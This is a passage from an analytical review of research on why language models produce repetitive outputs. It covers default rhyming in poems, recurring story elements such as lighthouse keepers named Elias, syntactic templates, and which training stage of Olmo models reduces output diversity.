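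Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, found the same default in nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 93% to 99% of their poems rhymed. Heuser ran the same rhyme-detection software on published verse by poets born since 1600. Between 84% and 91% of poems rhymed until the late nineteenth century, when the share fell to 70%, followed by 14% in the early twentieth century and 4% among postwar poets. The models therefore rhymed more than poets did in any period, though two of the six prompts asked for stanzas of four lines or groups of two, which may have encouraged rhyme.

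It is less clear whether newer models still rhyme by default. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 1.1 million poems from 16 models with public weights, in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. It counts which words the models rhymed but not what share of the poems rhymed, so it can't show whether the default has weakened. It does show that the vocabulary remains narrow. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". For a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

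Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. Part of this gap comes from sample size. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger sample contains more rare pairs, so the most common 1% includes more pairs. Published poets are also likely to be unusually inventive, as Matthews and Hamilton note.

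### Could web verse explain the rhymes?

Models could plausibly favour rhyming poetry because it is common in their training text. The web contains much verse that literary collections leave out, such as song lyrics, greeting-card messages and children's poems, and most of it probably rhymes. Older poems, which usually rhyme, are also out of copyright, so anyone can copy them. Walsh and colleagues cite a finding by D'Souza and Mimno that the best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem was its inclusion in a Norton anthology, a standard textbook. If famous poems appear many times in the training text, the typical poem a model writes could easily be in a style a century or two out of date.

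Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, mainly tested whether models could recognise poetic forms, but they also audited open training data for poems and tested whether models had memorised them. Heuser borrowed their method of searching Dolma for individual lines from known poems. For models with secret training data, Heuser instead checked whether they could complete a poem from memory. Poems found in Dolma or completed from memory were about as likely to rhyme as those that were not, except for a very small difference among well-known poems in Dolma.

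Heuser goes too far in concluding that the make-up of the training data can't explain the models' bias towards rhyme. The search recorded whether a poem was present but not how many times, so a nursery rhyme on thousands of pages would count the same as an obscure poem on one. It also started from literary collections, so it couldn't find lyrics or greeting cards. And it didn't cover the text before each poem, although the hypothesis depends on what kind of verse follows requests like the user's.

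A stronger objection is that the models often rhymed when instructed not to. On average, 53% of the poems that were meant to be unrhymed did rhyme, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. A poem introduced as free verse on a web page almost certainly doesn't rhyme, so a model that imitates web text well shouldn't rhyme after such an introduction either. Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding, since most of the models also rhymed when asked for "blank verse", which means unrhymed lines with a regular rhythm. But misunderstanding is less likely when the instruction is simply not to rhyme.

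The most direct evidence comes from Heuser, who gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 the first five lines of published poems, asked for the rest, and discarded any completions that seemed to come from memory. For poems by postwar poets, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time and the instruction-tuned version about 60%, compared with 4% of real postwar poems. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the pretraining text can't explain the difference between them.

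Even so, this test doesn't show how often the base model rhymes by default, because five lines of modern verse strongly suggest that the rest won't rhyme, whereas "write a poem" gives no hint. A better test would give the base model several contexts in which a poem is about to begin, such as the heading of a poetry page or a forum post asking for a poem, and count how many of its poems rhyme. If about 95% rhymed, web verse would be enough to explain the default, but if only half did, post-training would have to account for the rest.

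### Book reviews and computer programs

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared model outputs with human text for the same task. They define generative monoculture as a narrower spread of some attribute, such as how positive a review is, in a model's outputs than in the human text available for training. They distinguish the spread of responses to one prompt, such as reviews of a single book, from the spread across all prompts in a field. The distinction matters because a model could match the overall mix of good and bad reviews while giving the same verdict every time it reviews a particular book.

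For each of 742 books, they took ten reviews from the website Goodreads and had each model write up to ten. Software labelled every review positive or negative. The table shows how many books had an average above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which with ten reviews means that every review was positive.

| Source of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
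| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (Llama 2 after RLHF) | 82.1% |

The base model's percentage is close to the human reviewers', as the frequency hypothesis predicts, but the fine-tuned models' percentages are much higher. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reached 100% with the same prompt. Asking for reviews in the voices of particular people lowered Llama 2 Chat's percentage to 58.1%, still about 20 times the human figure.

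The measure makes the change look larger than it is. If every review had the same independent chance of being positive, 2.8% would correspond to a chance of about 70%, and 82.1% to about 98%. That is still a large shift, but it means that positive reviews were already a moderate majority and became nearly universal.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. Wu and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on Goodreads reviews because the dataset is popular, but they couldn't check. They also discarded outputs that looked incoherent, which may have affected some models more than others. Neither problem seems likely to explain the gap between the base model and the chat model, since both had the same pretraining.

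The team also compared human solutions to 100 easy programming problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' correct programs used a narrower range of algorithms and resembled one another much more closely than people's did. But the models were more than twice as accurate as the average human submission. If they had reproduced the mix of programs that people submit, they would have been wrong about as often as people are. So developers do move models away from the frequencies in human text, which is clearly what users want for programming.

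### Sentence patterns

The best direct evidence for the frequency hypothesis concerns grammar. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they called templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same template, although they share only the word "a".

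The researchers asked several models to summarise film reviews. On average, 95% of the summaries contained at least one template six words long, compared with 38% of the human-written texts (the reference summaries and the original reviews). This comparison overstates the difference, because longer texts have more chances to contain a template. Per word, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B used templates at almost the same rate as the human summaries (0.041 compared with 0.040). Some other models had much higher rates, such as Llama 3 70B at 0.151.

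OLMo's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could search it for the model's templates. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, and 75% of OLMo's templates were on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. The templates also ranked far higher, with a median position of about 338, against 9,651 for the other sequences. The model learned the templates early in training, since its first saved version, after 4 billion tokens, was already much better at predicting text that matched them than other text.

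So OLMo almost certainly learned these templates in pretraining, not from its fine-tuning examples. But the comparison with random sequences is a weak test, because templates are by definition patterns that recur often, and patterns common in one body of English are usually common in another. Templates from human summaries might well appear in Dolma just as often. Finding a template in the training text shows where the model could have learned it, but doesn't explain why some models use templates several times as often as people do.

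### Where the hypothesis works and where it fails

Frequency in the training text explains the output of base models well, including their grammar and stock phrases. It explains the output of assistants much less well, because they no longer match ordinary text closely. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo were worse than their base models at predicting the next token in web pages, news stories and even chat data, and remained worse after the team trained both kinds of model further on the same text.

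As the RLHF models generated text, they also gave the most likely next token a much higher probability, averaging nearly 90% compared with less than 70% for the base models. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared on average in 60% of an RLHF model's responses. These models are now old, but a model that just reproduced the frequencies in its pretraining text would not behave this way.

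The hypothesis also does not easily explain differences between developers. Matthews and Hamilton found the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems by each of Google's Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of poems by any other model. Developers all draw on much the same web text, so if web verse were the reason for "plea", other models should use it too. Google's selection of text may be unusual in some way that outsiders can't see, but a difference this large seems more likely to come from later training.

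These objections don't rule out one version of the hypothesis, that models favour a genre because it is common in their post-training examples. An assistant receives each request between special markers that rarely appear on ordinary web pages, so most of the text it has seen after such markers consists of example responses from post-training. If those examples include many rhymed quatrains or gentle fables, the genre is common in the context where the assistant writes its answers, even if it is rare on the web. The survey experiments show that a few thousand examples can be enough to change how varied a model's answers are. This version doesn't explain why the examples are stereotyped, but for many recent models the reason may be that another model wrote them.

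## Why do so many models write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias?

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouse stories in the training data of OLMo 7B Thinking, one of the four models they tested. They could do this because the Allen Institute, which makes OLMo, publishes its data. The other models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini. All four are small, which kept the cost of 20,000 stories to $180. Hamilton and Mimno report that larger models in the same families write similar stories, but their figures come only from the small ones.

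### How they chose the core words

To get a list of words to search for in a corpus, they had another model pick out the first names, settings and occupations in every story. Software then checked that each phrase occurred in the story, split the phrases into single words and kept the word in each category that was most common across the whole collection. After dropping words that fewer than half of the models used, they had 71 names, 247 settings and 345 occupations, or 663 words in total.

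They then used changepoint analysis, which finds where a series of numbers shifts to a new level, to separate the few very common words from the rest. This left 11 core words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six were occupations (clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), each in 1.9% to 6.6% of stories. At least one core word appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

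That figure is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno picked the words for being common in these same stories. Any collection's 11 best words, chosen this way, would appear in a fair share of its stories. But at most 1.4% of the Reddit stories contain any of the 11 (the total if no story contains two of them), even though they are about as long as the models' stories (roughly 675 words compared with 640). The selection method probably doesn't explain much of that gap.

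At least one of the words "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias" appeared in 66.6% of stories, but only 26.5% contained "Elias", so most were not about a lighthouse keeper of that name. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* misreported the first figure as Elias the lighthouse keeper appearing in two-thirds of stories. The name occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories, about 900 times in GPT's and OLMo's, and only 9 times in Claude's, although Claude used "lighthouse" more than any other model. The setting and the name may therefore need separate explanations.

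### The search through the training data

Hamilton and Mimno started with 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, about 287 million words. They also searched OLMo 3's pretraining data, which has about 3.89 billion documents, and its post-training data. They identified the fiction in both using a classifier trained on 200,000 passages that another model had labelled as fiction or not. The table gives uses per million words.

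| Word | Stories by all four models | Stories by OLMo alone | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels. The training data is OLMo's, so the fairest comparison is with OLMo's own stories. In those stories, "Elias" is 17 times as common as in the post-training fiction, and "lighthouse" is 194 times as common. OLMo is therefore not reproducing the overall frequencies in any of these collections.

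The post-training data may still have influenced the names. The fiction in that data uses "Elara" most, then "Elias", then "Mara". OLMo's stories have the same order, whereas web fiction has the reverse. Three names would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence. "Elara" is twice as common as "Elias" in the post-training fiction but seven times as common in OLMo's stories, as we would expect if training amplified small leads.

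Word frequency is also a poor guide to models' favourites in a much simpler task. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the most popular answer was also the answer most common in English. "Carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers and "potato" under 1%, although "potato" is the more common word. If models had picked answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%.

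But Parikh counted every use of a word, so "carrot" might still be the more common answer when people name a vegetable. Within a category, more common words did tend to get more answers (the average rank correlation was 0.30).

### How much could classifier errors matter?

The fiction classifier is a weak point in the search. Hamilton and Mimno tested it on 400 passages, half of them fiction. It found 98% of the fiction (196 of 200 passages), and three-quarters of the passages it flagged were fiction, a precision of 0.75. But precision depends on the proportion of fiction in the sample. The test figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 65 of the 200 other passages, or 33%.

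Suppose that only 5% of web documents are fiction. Out of 1,000 documents, the classifier would flag 49 of the 50 that are fiction and about 310 of the 950 that aren't, so only about 14% of the flagged documents would be fiction. The measured rate for "Elias", 4.0 per million words, would then come mostly from other text. If the wrongly flagged documents use the name at the same rate as the rest of the web (2.2) and are about as long as the fiction, we can solve for the true rate x:

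4.0 = 0.14x + 0.86 × 2.2

This gives about 15 uses per million words, nearly four times the published figure but still far below 2,428. The share of fiction could be lower than 5%, since only 33 million documents in the pretraining data, or 0.85%, are labelled as literature. With 1% fiction, the corrected rate would be about 63, still only a fourteenth of OLMo's own rate. If Hamilton and Mimno ran the classifier only on the documents labelled as literature, where fiction is much more common, the correction would be smaller.

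The same error could matter more for the post-training data, where the gap is narrower. If only a quarter of the flagged examples were really stories, the true rate for "Elias" would be about 210, and OLMo's rate would be just over four times as high. For "lighthouse", the true rate would be about 27, compared with 1,959 in OLMo's stories. So classifier errors might explain a good part of the gap for "Elias" but very little of the gap for "lighthouse".

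### What the counts leave open

A bigger problem is that these rates cover all fiction, whereas the frequency hypothesis depends on the stories written in response to requests like the user's. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, presumably because users asked for it. A model trained on those examples would be unlikely to write fan fiction when the prompt is just "write a story".

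Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain a core word. The frequency hypothesis could still be right if most of those 3,053 stories answered bare requests and few of the others did. Hamilton and Mimno sorted the stories by topic and found the lighthouse stories especially concentrated in generic fiction, which fits this idea, although they didn't dominate any topic. The study didn't count the answers to bare requests separately, but anyone could, because the data is public.

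The share of stories with a core word rises with each stage of the training data, from 3.0% of the 68,674 stories for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% of the 6,876 for DPO and 10.9% of the 3,408 for reinforcement learning. This rise doesn't show that preference training pushed OLMo towards lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected responses contain core words just as often, the pairs do little to train the model to use them more.

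The figure for reinforcement learning is even harder to interpret, because at that stage the model learns from scores on its own responses. Ettinger and colleagues describe the data for it as a set of challenging prompts, so OLMo didn't necessarily learn to imitate the stories in it. The share of stories with a core word also varies widely by source. Stories derived from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, make up three-quarters of the total, and only 2.6% of them contain a core word. The share is 20.4% in a dataset of requests with several constraints. The rise between stages may therefore reflect where the stories came from.

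The study is also limited because Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of only one of their four models, and they didn't sample its base model. They didn't retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories, so they haven't shown that those stories caused the pattern. Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the findings when they call the study an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents.

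Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran small experiments of both missing kinds, but with metaphors instead of stories. When they gave a Llama 3.1 base model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to varied things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same phrase in front, the Olmo 3 base model compared time to a thief 85% of the time, and a Qwen base model compared hope to a lighthouse in 34% of cases. So a base model can have a strong favourite that appears only when the text looks like an assistant's reply. The same might happen with stories, though these favourites could come from chatbot conversations in the pretraining data.

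In a separate experiment, the Llama base model was fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison's share reached only 1% to 12%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, but five to seven copies did.

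These results suggest that a few lighthouse stories in post-training could have a large effect if the base model already favoured lighthouses in that context. They also make it less likely that a handful of examples created the preference from nothing. But 3,053 stories is far more than a handful, and Fortier and colleagues used a much smaller dataset than commercial developers do.

### Does training favour safe stories?

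Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the "safest" stories. They leave this idea for later work to test. The idea could explain why OLMo rarely writes fan fiction or crude jokes even though its post-training data contains plenty of both.

Avoiding risky subjects at most removes many of the alternatives. Something else must explain why models favour lighthouses among the subjects that remain, because a story about a school play or a broken-down bus would be just as safe. Researchers could test whether raters or reward models score stories with lighthouses higher than equally harmless stories without them.

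### Do models copy one another?

Hamilton has also proposed that models inherit the stories from one another. In an email that Cole (2026) quotes in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, Hamilton compares the models to a family tree with GPT-3.5 at its root. Some WildChat conversations contain stories in the lighthouse style. Developers trained models on WildChat, then used those models to write training data for newer ones, and so passed the style on "like a virus".

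This would explain why models from competing companies share a setting that is rare in human writing. There is also good evidence that this kind of copying happens. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe their earlier study of models fine-tuned on text written by Claude. A fictional "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in the output of models trained on five unrelated subjects, because Claude had used her as its default character in the training data.

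But the evidence that WildChat is the source of the lighthouse stories is weak. Only 166 of its million conversations contain "Elias", and core words are rarer in the stories derived from it than in most other parts of OLMo's post-training data. If the stories originated with GPT-3.5, it's also odd that the current GPT model uses "Mara" most often and that Claude hardly uses "Elias" at all, since the setting would have to be copied while the names changed.

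That is possible, because favourite names can change quickly. Brzozowski and Chung asked each of nine versions of Claude for 30 biographies of fictional experts. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's biographies but only 6% of those by the later Sonnet 4.6. They believe Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name, but infer this only from its decline. Other model families had different favourites, such as "Aris Thorne" for Gemini and "Elara Voss" for GPT. Even if the lighthouse did spread between models by copying, we would still need to know why the first model wrote about one.

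The reason models favor the name Elias will become harder to find by counting words on the web. Cole found "Elias Thorne" on Amazon as a fantasy hero, a musician and an author. On Zenodo, a repository for research papers, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records from nonexistent journals, with "Elena Vasquez" as the most frequent author. Developers may train future models on such pages, so if a later corpus contains many Eliases, earlier models may have written them.

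### What happens when a favourite name is banned?

Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied names in a larger set of 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Their 20 models include several versions of the same system, for example with reasoning switched on or off. Each prompt supplied five small pictures, or a list of what they showed, and the story had to include all five in order. These prompts constrained the plot much more than "write a story" does, but the names still repeated. On average, 21% of a model's named characters had that model's most common name.

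Real-world popularity doesn't fully explain the models' favourite names. "Elara" accounted for 18% of named characters in the English stories but isn't among the 100 most popular names in the US records that the researchers checked. In French, "Léo" was the most common name both in the stories and among newborns in 2020, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the births.

The researchers then tried a general instruction to avoid clichéd names, but it made no significant difference. When they instead gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names to avoid, new favourites emerged. Ministral 3 14B switched from "Elias" to "Veyra", which it used 42 times in about 200 stories, compared with 30 for "Elias" before the ban. Gemma 3 27B switched from "Tiber" to "Hemlock", and Qwen 3.6 35B from "Elara" to "Zog".

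Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because squeezing one part makes another bulge. The comparison is a little misleading, since most of the repetition went away. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7% to 1.6% on average, and the most common name's share fell from 21% to 8%. But Llama 3.3 70B got worse. It rarely named its characters at first, but used "Zorvath" 78 times after receiving the list. The bans also pushed models towards invented names. In the English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in the US records fell from 52% to 20%.

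Frequency in training text is unlikely to explain why "Zog" and "Veyra" became favourites. The narrowing hypothesis fits better, because the models settled on new names once the old ones were unavailable. The ban may also have contributed, since a long list of forbidden names could be read as a request for something exotic.

In a more effective method, each model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. Software picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This alone cut repetition by 89%, so the models could produce many other names but seldom did so by default. When the software also rejected names that had already become too common, the chance of a match fell to 0.4%.

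It isn't clear whether the plots became more varied too. When the software penalised common names instead of rejecting them, stories by 14 of the 20 models became slightly less alike, but the new names alone could account for that. Stories written without the pictures were more alike to begin with, and the researchers didn't test this method on them.

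## At which stage of training does variety disappear?

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If they publish the checkpoint from the end of each stage, researchers can run every checkpoint on the same prompts with the same settings and see at which stage variety falls. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, so any difference between consecutive checkpoints should come from the stage between them.

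Comparing finished models gives only weak evidence about which stage of training reduces variety. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The newest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, repeated the same names and plots whatever kind of author the prompt described, and Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause. But OpenAI had also tuned that model for conversation and kept its training data secret, and the study had no base model for comparison, so the repetition could have come from any of several changes.

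### Three branches of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with about 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model. The "Think" line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" line, which answers directly, went through the same three stages with different data. The developers trained six "RL-Zero" models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

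Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values, and most had about 500 prompts. The main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. Su and colleagues advise against this measure, but the differences here are large, and the Vendi score also fell sharply. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

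| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the training data matters as well as the method. Think's SFT examples came from just two models, whose answers probably resembled one another, while Instruct's came from more sources. On this reading, Think lost most of its variety at SFT because its examples were narrow, so little was left to lose at DPO. The two lines still ended with similar levels of variety, so the data may affect when variety disappears more than how much disappears.

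The comparison has a serious confound because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. At that point only 38% of the base model's diversity was left, and Instruct's SFT raised that to 62%. The table's 38% net loss for Instruct therefore combines a larger earlier loss with a partial recovery.

This supports the idea that data matters, since supervised fine-tuning restored some variety here, as it did when Skobelev and colleagues trained models on varied human answers. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the base model had been trained directly on the Instruct data. It's also a poor test of whether using more teacher models helps, because the Instruct data differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning and adding function calls. A better test would be to train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers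 from two models and the other with answers from many.

The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless either. The rewards mostly covered tasks such as mathematics and programming, so training the model may have left its behaviour on other tasks unchanged. On school mathematics problems, where the reward applied directly, the Instruct line's reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The rewards also came from checking answers, so the study doesn't test classic RLHF.

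### What happened to the stories

For stories, the contrast between the two lines almost disappears. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story premises and human stories from Reddit. They used the Vendi score to estimate the effective number of different stories in each set of 16, and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the stories with the base model's.

| Stage | Think: effective number | Think: wins against base | Instruct: effective number | Instruct: wins against base |
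|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | | 6.9 | |
| After SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| After DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 97.3% | 2.6 | 97.3% |

Measured by embedding distance, SFT removed 56% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 49% in the Instruct line, while DPO removed 6% and 9%. These figures slightly understate DPO's effect, because it could only remove diversity that SFT had left. DPO removed about 15% of the remaining distance in one line and 18% in the other, which is still far less than SFT removed.

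Most of the improvement in quality also came with SFT. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, but their stories won only about half their comparisons. So every model that wrote much better stories also wrote more similar ones. The win rates are weaker evidence than the diversity figures, since an automated judge may favour polished writing for its own sake. The judge also sees only one pair of stories at a time, so it can't penalise a model for repeating a good story.

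The wording of the stories became more varied. A measure of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model. Part of the rise may come from the base model repeating its own phrases, as base models often do at low temperatures. But the rise also fits earlier comparisons, in which models expressed similar ideas in different words.

The low temperature doesn't explain the fall in variety. The base model had an effective number of 7.9 at its recommended settings and 6.9 at the settings used for every model, so using the same settings slightly understated the fall.

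Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning caused the sameness, by making the Think models skip it. For stories, the average distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model, so most of the narrowing must be in the weights. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, which contradicts their conclusion that skipping the reasoning doesn't restore variety on any task. But those summaries were much worse, so the extra variety may have been of little use.

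None of these results shows at which stage lighthouses came to dominate the stories. The Vendi score estimates how many kinds of story a model writes, not which kinds, and the prompts supplied premises, so the models weren't choosing their own. Hamilton and Mimno found that the share of core words rises from stage to stage, but they measured this in the training data, not the output. To find the stage responsible, researchers would have to give every Olmo 3 checkpoint only the request "write a story" and count the stories that feature a lighthouse.

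### Removing bad answers or losing good ones?

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 16 times. Eight answers are correct and use the same method, and the other eight are wrong in different ways. Training that removes the errors will make the answers more alike without taking away anything users wanted.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance between correct answers only, on six tasks where a program could check them, to separate this quality control from real narrowing. If the correct answers became more alike too, the model had lost acceptable alternatives. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of these tasks. The last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers, to estimate roughly how much of the loss was real narrowing.

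| Task | Fall in distance, all answers | Fall in distance, correct answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give broadly similar percentages, except that they put real narrowing at 38% for the basic Python problems, which doesn't match their own table. Either way, the amount of real narrowing depends heavily on the task. Errors seem to account for nearly all the lost variety on HumanEval but almost none on IFEval, where a prompt might ask for an essay without commas.

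The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them, and fewer than a fifth of the base model's programs for this task were correct. The base model's figure therefore comes mostly from easy problems, which may have few sensible solutions.

Loss of variety among correct answers is a practical problem even when users want only one answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other model's by 7.

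Stories have no correct answer, so nobody can divide the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 in this way. Some of the base model's 6.9 probably came from stories that strayed from the premise or made no sense. Thennal and Hatzel left a base model out of their comparison for similar reasons. A researcher could make a better estimate by having people discard the incoherent stories before measuring the rest.

But quality control is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the Instruct line, the stories after SFT were already beating the base model's 93% of the time, so there can't have been many incoherent ones left to remove. Yet the effective number kept falling after SFT, from 3.2 to 2.6.

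### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

Earlier researchers disagreed about at which stage of training variety disappears. The models they studied are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have changed both their training methods and the sources of their training examples, but these studies are still the ones usually cited in the dispute.

The main evidence that RLHF reduces variety comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found in 2023 that it produced less varied responses than SFT. Their baseline was the SFT model, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

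O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity after each training stage in a controlled series of models. They distinguished the spread of probability over the next token from the variety of whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Later papers simplify this result in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing the loss of diversity to the reward stage, while Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, cite it as evidence that SFT alone reduces diversity.

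More recent studies point to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues report that Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) places the loss at SFT. As SFT continued, the models became more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries. Reinforcement learning didn't reverse the decline.

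The choice of task probably explains part of the disagreement. In the Olmo 3 Instruct line, DPO removed 53% and 44% of the base model's diversity on two sets of news summaries, while SFT removed 20% and 37%. On stories, SFT removed 49% and DPO only 9%. Researchers studying the same model could therefore blame SFT or preference training, depending on the task they chose. This may help explain Kirk and colleagues' result, which Karouzos and colleagues cite as evidence about summarisation. It doesn't explain Peeperkorn and colleagues' result, because they also studied stories. Their models may have had more varied SFT examples, or their measures may have picked up something different.

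A second stage-by-stage test matches the Olmo 3 results for stories. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled four checkpoints of the older OLMo 2, drawing ten responses to each prompt. They scored variety using a separate base model that processes the responses in sequence. The score is low if earlier responses make later ones easy to predict, and an adjustment also lowers it for incoherent text.

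On 150 general prompts, the average diversity score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three-quarters of the loss came at SFT. On 39 prompts chosen to allow varied answers, SFT accounted for about 63% of the loss. The responses stopped after 100 tokens, so the scores cover only the beginnings of longer answers. According to the paper's text, the drop at DPO on the general prompts was statistically significant, but one entry in its table implies that it was not. The entry looks like a mistake, since the drop was large compared with the variation between prompts.

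The choice between SFT and preference training may matter less than how one-sided the training data is. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The preferred answer was always on the same side of the cultural divide. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side increasingly dominant, including on topics missing from the training data and in open-ended answers. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

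This experiment shows that each method can narrow a model's answers, but not how much each does so in practice, because real training data is rarely so one-sided. As training continued, the models also became worse at arguing for the other side, even when the prompt told them to. Usually they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to that side. Dierking and colleagues restored much of this ability with extra training on recognition alone, while the default answers stayed mostly the same, so a narrow default and an inability to give other answers are partly separate problems.

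For stories by recent open models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) currently looks like the larger cause of lost variety, with preference training narrowing the output further. This counts against the common claim that RLHF alone made chatbots repetitive. Human or automated raters may still contribute to the loss during SFT, because SFT examples often come from models that have already been through preference training and may carry over its effects.

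### The chat template

A chat template puts special markers around each request to an assistant. Yun and colleagues found that using one makes outputs less varied even when the weights stay the same.

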